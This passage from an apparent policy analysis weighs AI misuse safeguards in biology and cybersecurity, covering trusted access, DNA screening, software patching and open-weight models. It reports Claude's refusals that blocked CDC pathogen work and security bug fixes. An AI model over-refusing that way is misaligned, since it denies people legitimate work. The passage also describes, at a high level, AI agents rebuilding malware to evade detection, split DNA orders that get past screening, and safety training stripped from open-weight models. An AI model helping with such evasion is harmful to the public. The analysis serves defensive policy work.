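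The case in biology is much less well documented. The Next Web reports that Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, who were working with pathogen information during a hantavirus outbreak. The report doesn't specify the date, the model or the request. The CDC sent staff to help passengers after an outbreak on a cruise ship in spring 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The CDC is not even a player* (2026). If the researchers were working on that outbreak, the block probably came before Anthropic launched Fable 5 with unusually strict biology safeguards.

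Both organizations would have been easy to identify if anyone had checked. Public health agencies are also few enough that a developer could approve all of them in advance. A developer can't approve every organization that might suffer a cyberattack, because almost any organization with a computer network might. Trusted access can therefore solve more of the emergency problem in biology than in cybersecurity.

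Safeguards also draw complaints from people doing everyday security work. In July 2026, a developer claimed that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to fix. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, repeated the claim as evidence that American safeguards were hurting American companies. Nobody appears to have verified it. If the claim is true, Claude's refusals were probably false positives, because Anthropic classes repairing known flaws as benign and lets people do it without joining its program.

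### What else a biological attacker needs

Getting information from a model is only a small step toward a biological attack, as Guerra told RAND. Someone other than the AI developer has a chance to intervene at each physical step that follows.

In *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, RAND (2026) recommends nine measures for doing so:

- Three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools. They include safeguards for open-source models and managed access to sensitive systems.
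- One expands the screening of customers and products, so that suppliers don't sell attackers the ingredients of a weapon.
- Three are meant to deter attackers through early warning, tracing an attack to its source, and a fast response to outbreaks.
- Two detect misuse by monitoring how people use AI models and by sharing warning signs among companies, agencies and governments.

Different measures work on different attackers. RAND expects that cutting off materials and information could stop a lone individual with few resources. A state program can get around such barriers, so there RAND puts more weight on making an attack expensive and likely to be traced. Guerra similarly thinks that model safeguards might stop a lone attacker, but that safeguards alone wouldn't slow down a sophisticated state.

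Screening focuses on synthetic DNA, which companies make to order. A supplier can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous pathogens and check that the customer has a legitimate reason for it. Harvard's Belfer Center recommends that the United States require screening and customer checks for all orders longer than 50 nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code. An attacker might split a dangerous sequence into harmless-looking pieces and buy them from several suppliers, so the center also proposes a central system that could detect these split orders.

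These barriers change how good a model's safeguards have to be. With no outside barriers, the miss rate has to stay below L ÷ (N × H), where L is the most harm per year that the developer will accept, N is the number of harmful requests and H is the average harm per miss. If outside barriers prevent a share s of that harm, the miss rate only has to stay below

L ÷ (N × H × (1 − s))

If outside barriers prevent 90% of the harm, the developer can tolerate ten times as many misses as it could without them. But the barriers don't help the classifier distinguish a vaccine project from a weapons project, so reaching a given miss rate takes just as much work.

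A failure of the model's safeguards can also weaken outside barriers. If a model helped attackers evade DNA screening, and s fell from 90% to 50%, the developer could tolerate only twice as many misses as it could with no barriers. Developers therefore have good reason to be especially strict about requests for ways around screening, and doing so would block few legitimate users.

The need for materials and laboratory skill may also stop fewer attackers over time. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) argues that cheaper DNA synthesis and standard laboratory kits have made materials less of an obstacle. RAND warns that AI is lowering the technical barriers too. It adds that some of its nine measures will take years to put in place and that several lose effectiveness if the United States acts alone. An attacker who can't buy DNA from an American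 supplier may find one abroad that doesn't screen orders.

Fast outbreak response depends on agencies that may not be ready. After the cruise ship hantavirus outbreak, Jeanne Marrazzo, who heads the Infectious Diseases Society of America, told the Los Angeles Times that the country was "not prepared" for a disease threat. That outbreak was a fairly mild test because hantavirus doesn't spread easily between people.

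Sharing warning signs is the part of RAND's plan most likely to make safeguards easier to build as well as less critical. The Belfer Center wants DNA suppliers to report customers who fail their legitimacy checks. If those reports reached AI developers, a developer could learn that someone asking about virus production had just failed to explain a DNA order, which it couldn't learn from the text of the request.

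### Repairing software

Someone planning a cyberattack needs little more than a computer, internet access and a weakness in the target's defenses, so no supplier can notice an unusual order. The best barrier outside the model is better software, because attackers can't exploit a flaw that everyone has repaired.

AI can help defenders find software flaws before attackers do. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, gave a small group of organizations early access to its strongest models for this purpose. In August, the company added Mythos 5 to its Claude Security product and started a $35 million fund to secure open-source software (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). Volunteers maintain much of that software and often have little time to fix the flaws a model finds.

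A software repair, or patch, doesn't protect anyone until they install it, and Gleave pointed out that hospitals can take more than a year to do so. In the meantime, the patch can show attackers where the flaw is. Anthropic describes criminals who race to exploit newly patched flaws before their victims update.

Some attackers are also getting faster at evading defenses. Anthropic's September report describes a Russian-speaking espionage group that used AI to monitor whether security products recognized its malware. Whenever one did, the group's AI agents rebuilt the malware until it escaped detection. Security companies can no longer count on slowing such a group for long by learning to recognize its current tools.

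Gleave is more hopeful about removing whole classes of flaws. Developers can rewrite programs in memory-safe languages, which prevent many common errors in how software handles memory. They can also use formal verification to prove mathematically that a program does what its specification requires. As they do this, cyber attack requests that the public classifier misses should cause less harm. But the classifier will still have to distinguish attackers from defenders, possibly for decades, since old software tends to stay in use.

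Barriers outside the model are stronger in biology today, because an attacker needs materials and skill, but AI may weaken them. Cybersecurity has weaker barriers, but they could improve if defenders repair software faster than attackers find new flaws. Biology's closest equivalent to a software patch is a vaccine, and even a good one has to reach millions of people before it can stop an outbreak.

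### Models that anyone can download

An open-weight model runs on the user's own computer, so its developer can't check accounts, monitor requests or make anyone use a classifier. The only safeguard left is whatever restraint the developer trained into the model. Guerra told RAND that her team tested several open-weight models for biological risk and found this restraint "pretty trivial and low-cost" to remove. The models were also quite comparable in capability to the leading closed models.

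Gleave's team at FAR.AI tests every leading open-weight model and has never needed more than a few hours to get past its safeguards, according to The Cognitive Revolution. A determined expert needs weeks to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's or Anthropic's best models.

Open-weight models limit what a closed model's safeguards can achieve, however accurate those safeguards are. Suppose 80% of the attackers whom a safeguard blocks can get equally good help from an open-weight model. If the safeguard misses 5% of attackers, 81% of all attackers get help from one of the two models. If the developer reduces the misses to 1%, about 80% still do. Without the open-weight model, the same improvement would cut the number of attackers who get help by four-fifths.

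Substitutes reduce the benefit of building a better safeguard for the closed model, but they don't make that safeguard any easier to build. Every mistaken block still hinders legitimate users, who can also switch models, as Hugging Face did.

How much this matters in each domain depends on what open-weight models can do there. Guerra's results suggest that it already matters in biology. In cybersecurity, Saebo and colleagues showed that open-weight models can write working exploits for some known vulnerabilities. But an attacker who needs to find new flaws in well-defended systems may still want the strongest closed model.

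Developers of open-weight models could leave dangerous material out of the training data, as OpenAI did with its gpt-oss models. Gleave considers this one of the more promising options, since users can't get at knowledge the model never had just by disabling its safeguards. Further training could restore some of the missing knowledge, however. The approach probably suits biology better than cybersecurity, where defenders need models that understand malicious software.

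Gleave expects that if every American developer adopted the best current safeguards, much of the remaining misuse would move to open-weight models, most of which come from China. Strong safeguards on closed models would then mainly delay misuse until open-weight models catch up. In cybersecurity, defenders can use the stronger models during that delay to find and repair flaws before attackers get the same capabilities. In biology, the delay is useful mainly if governments and DNA suppliers use it to improve screening and outbreak response.
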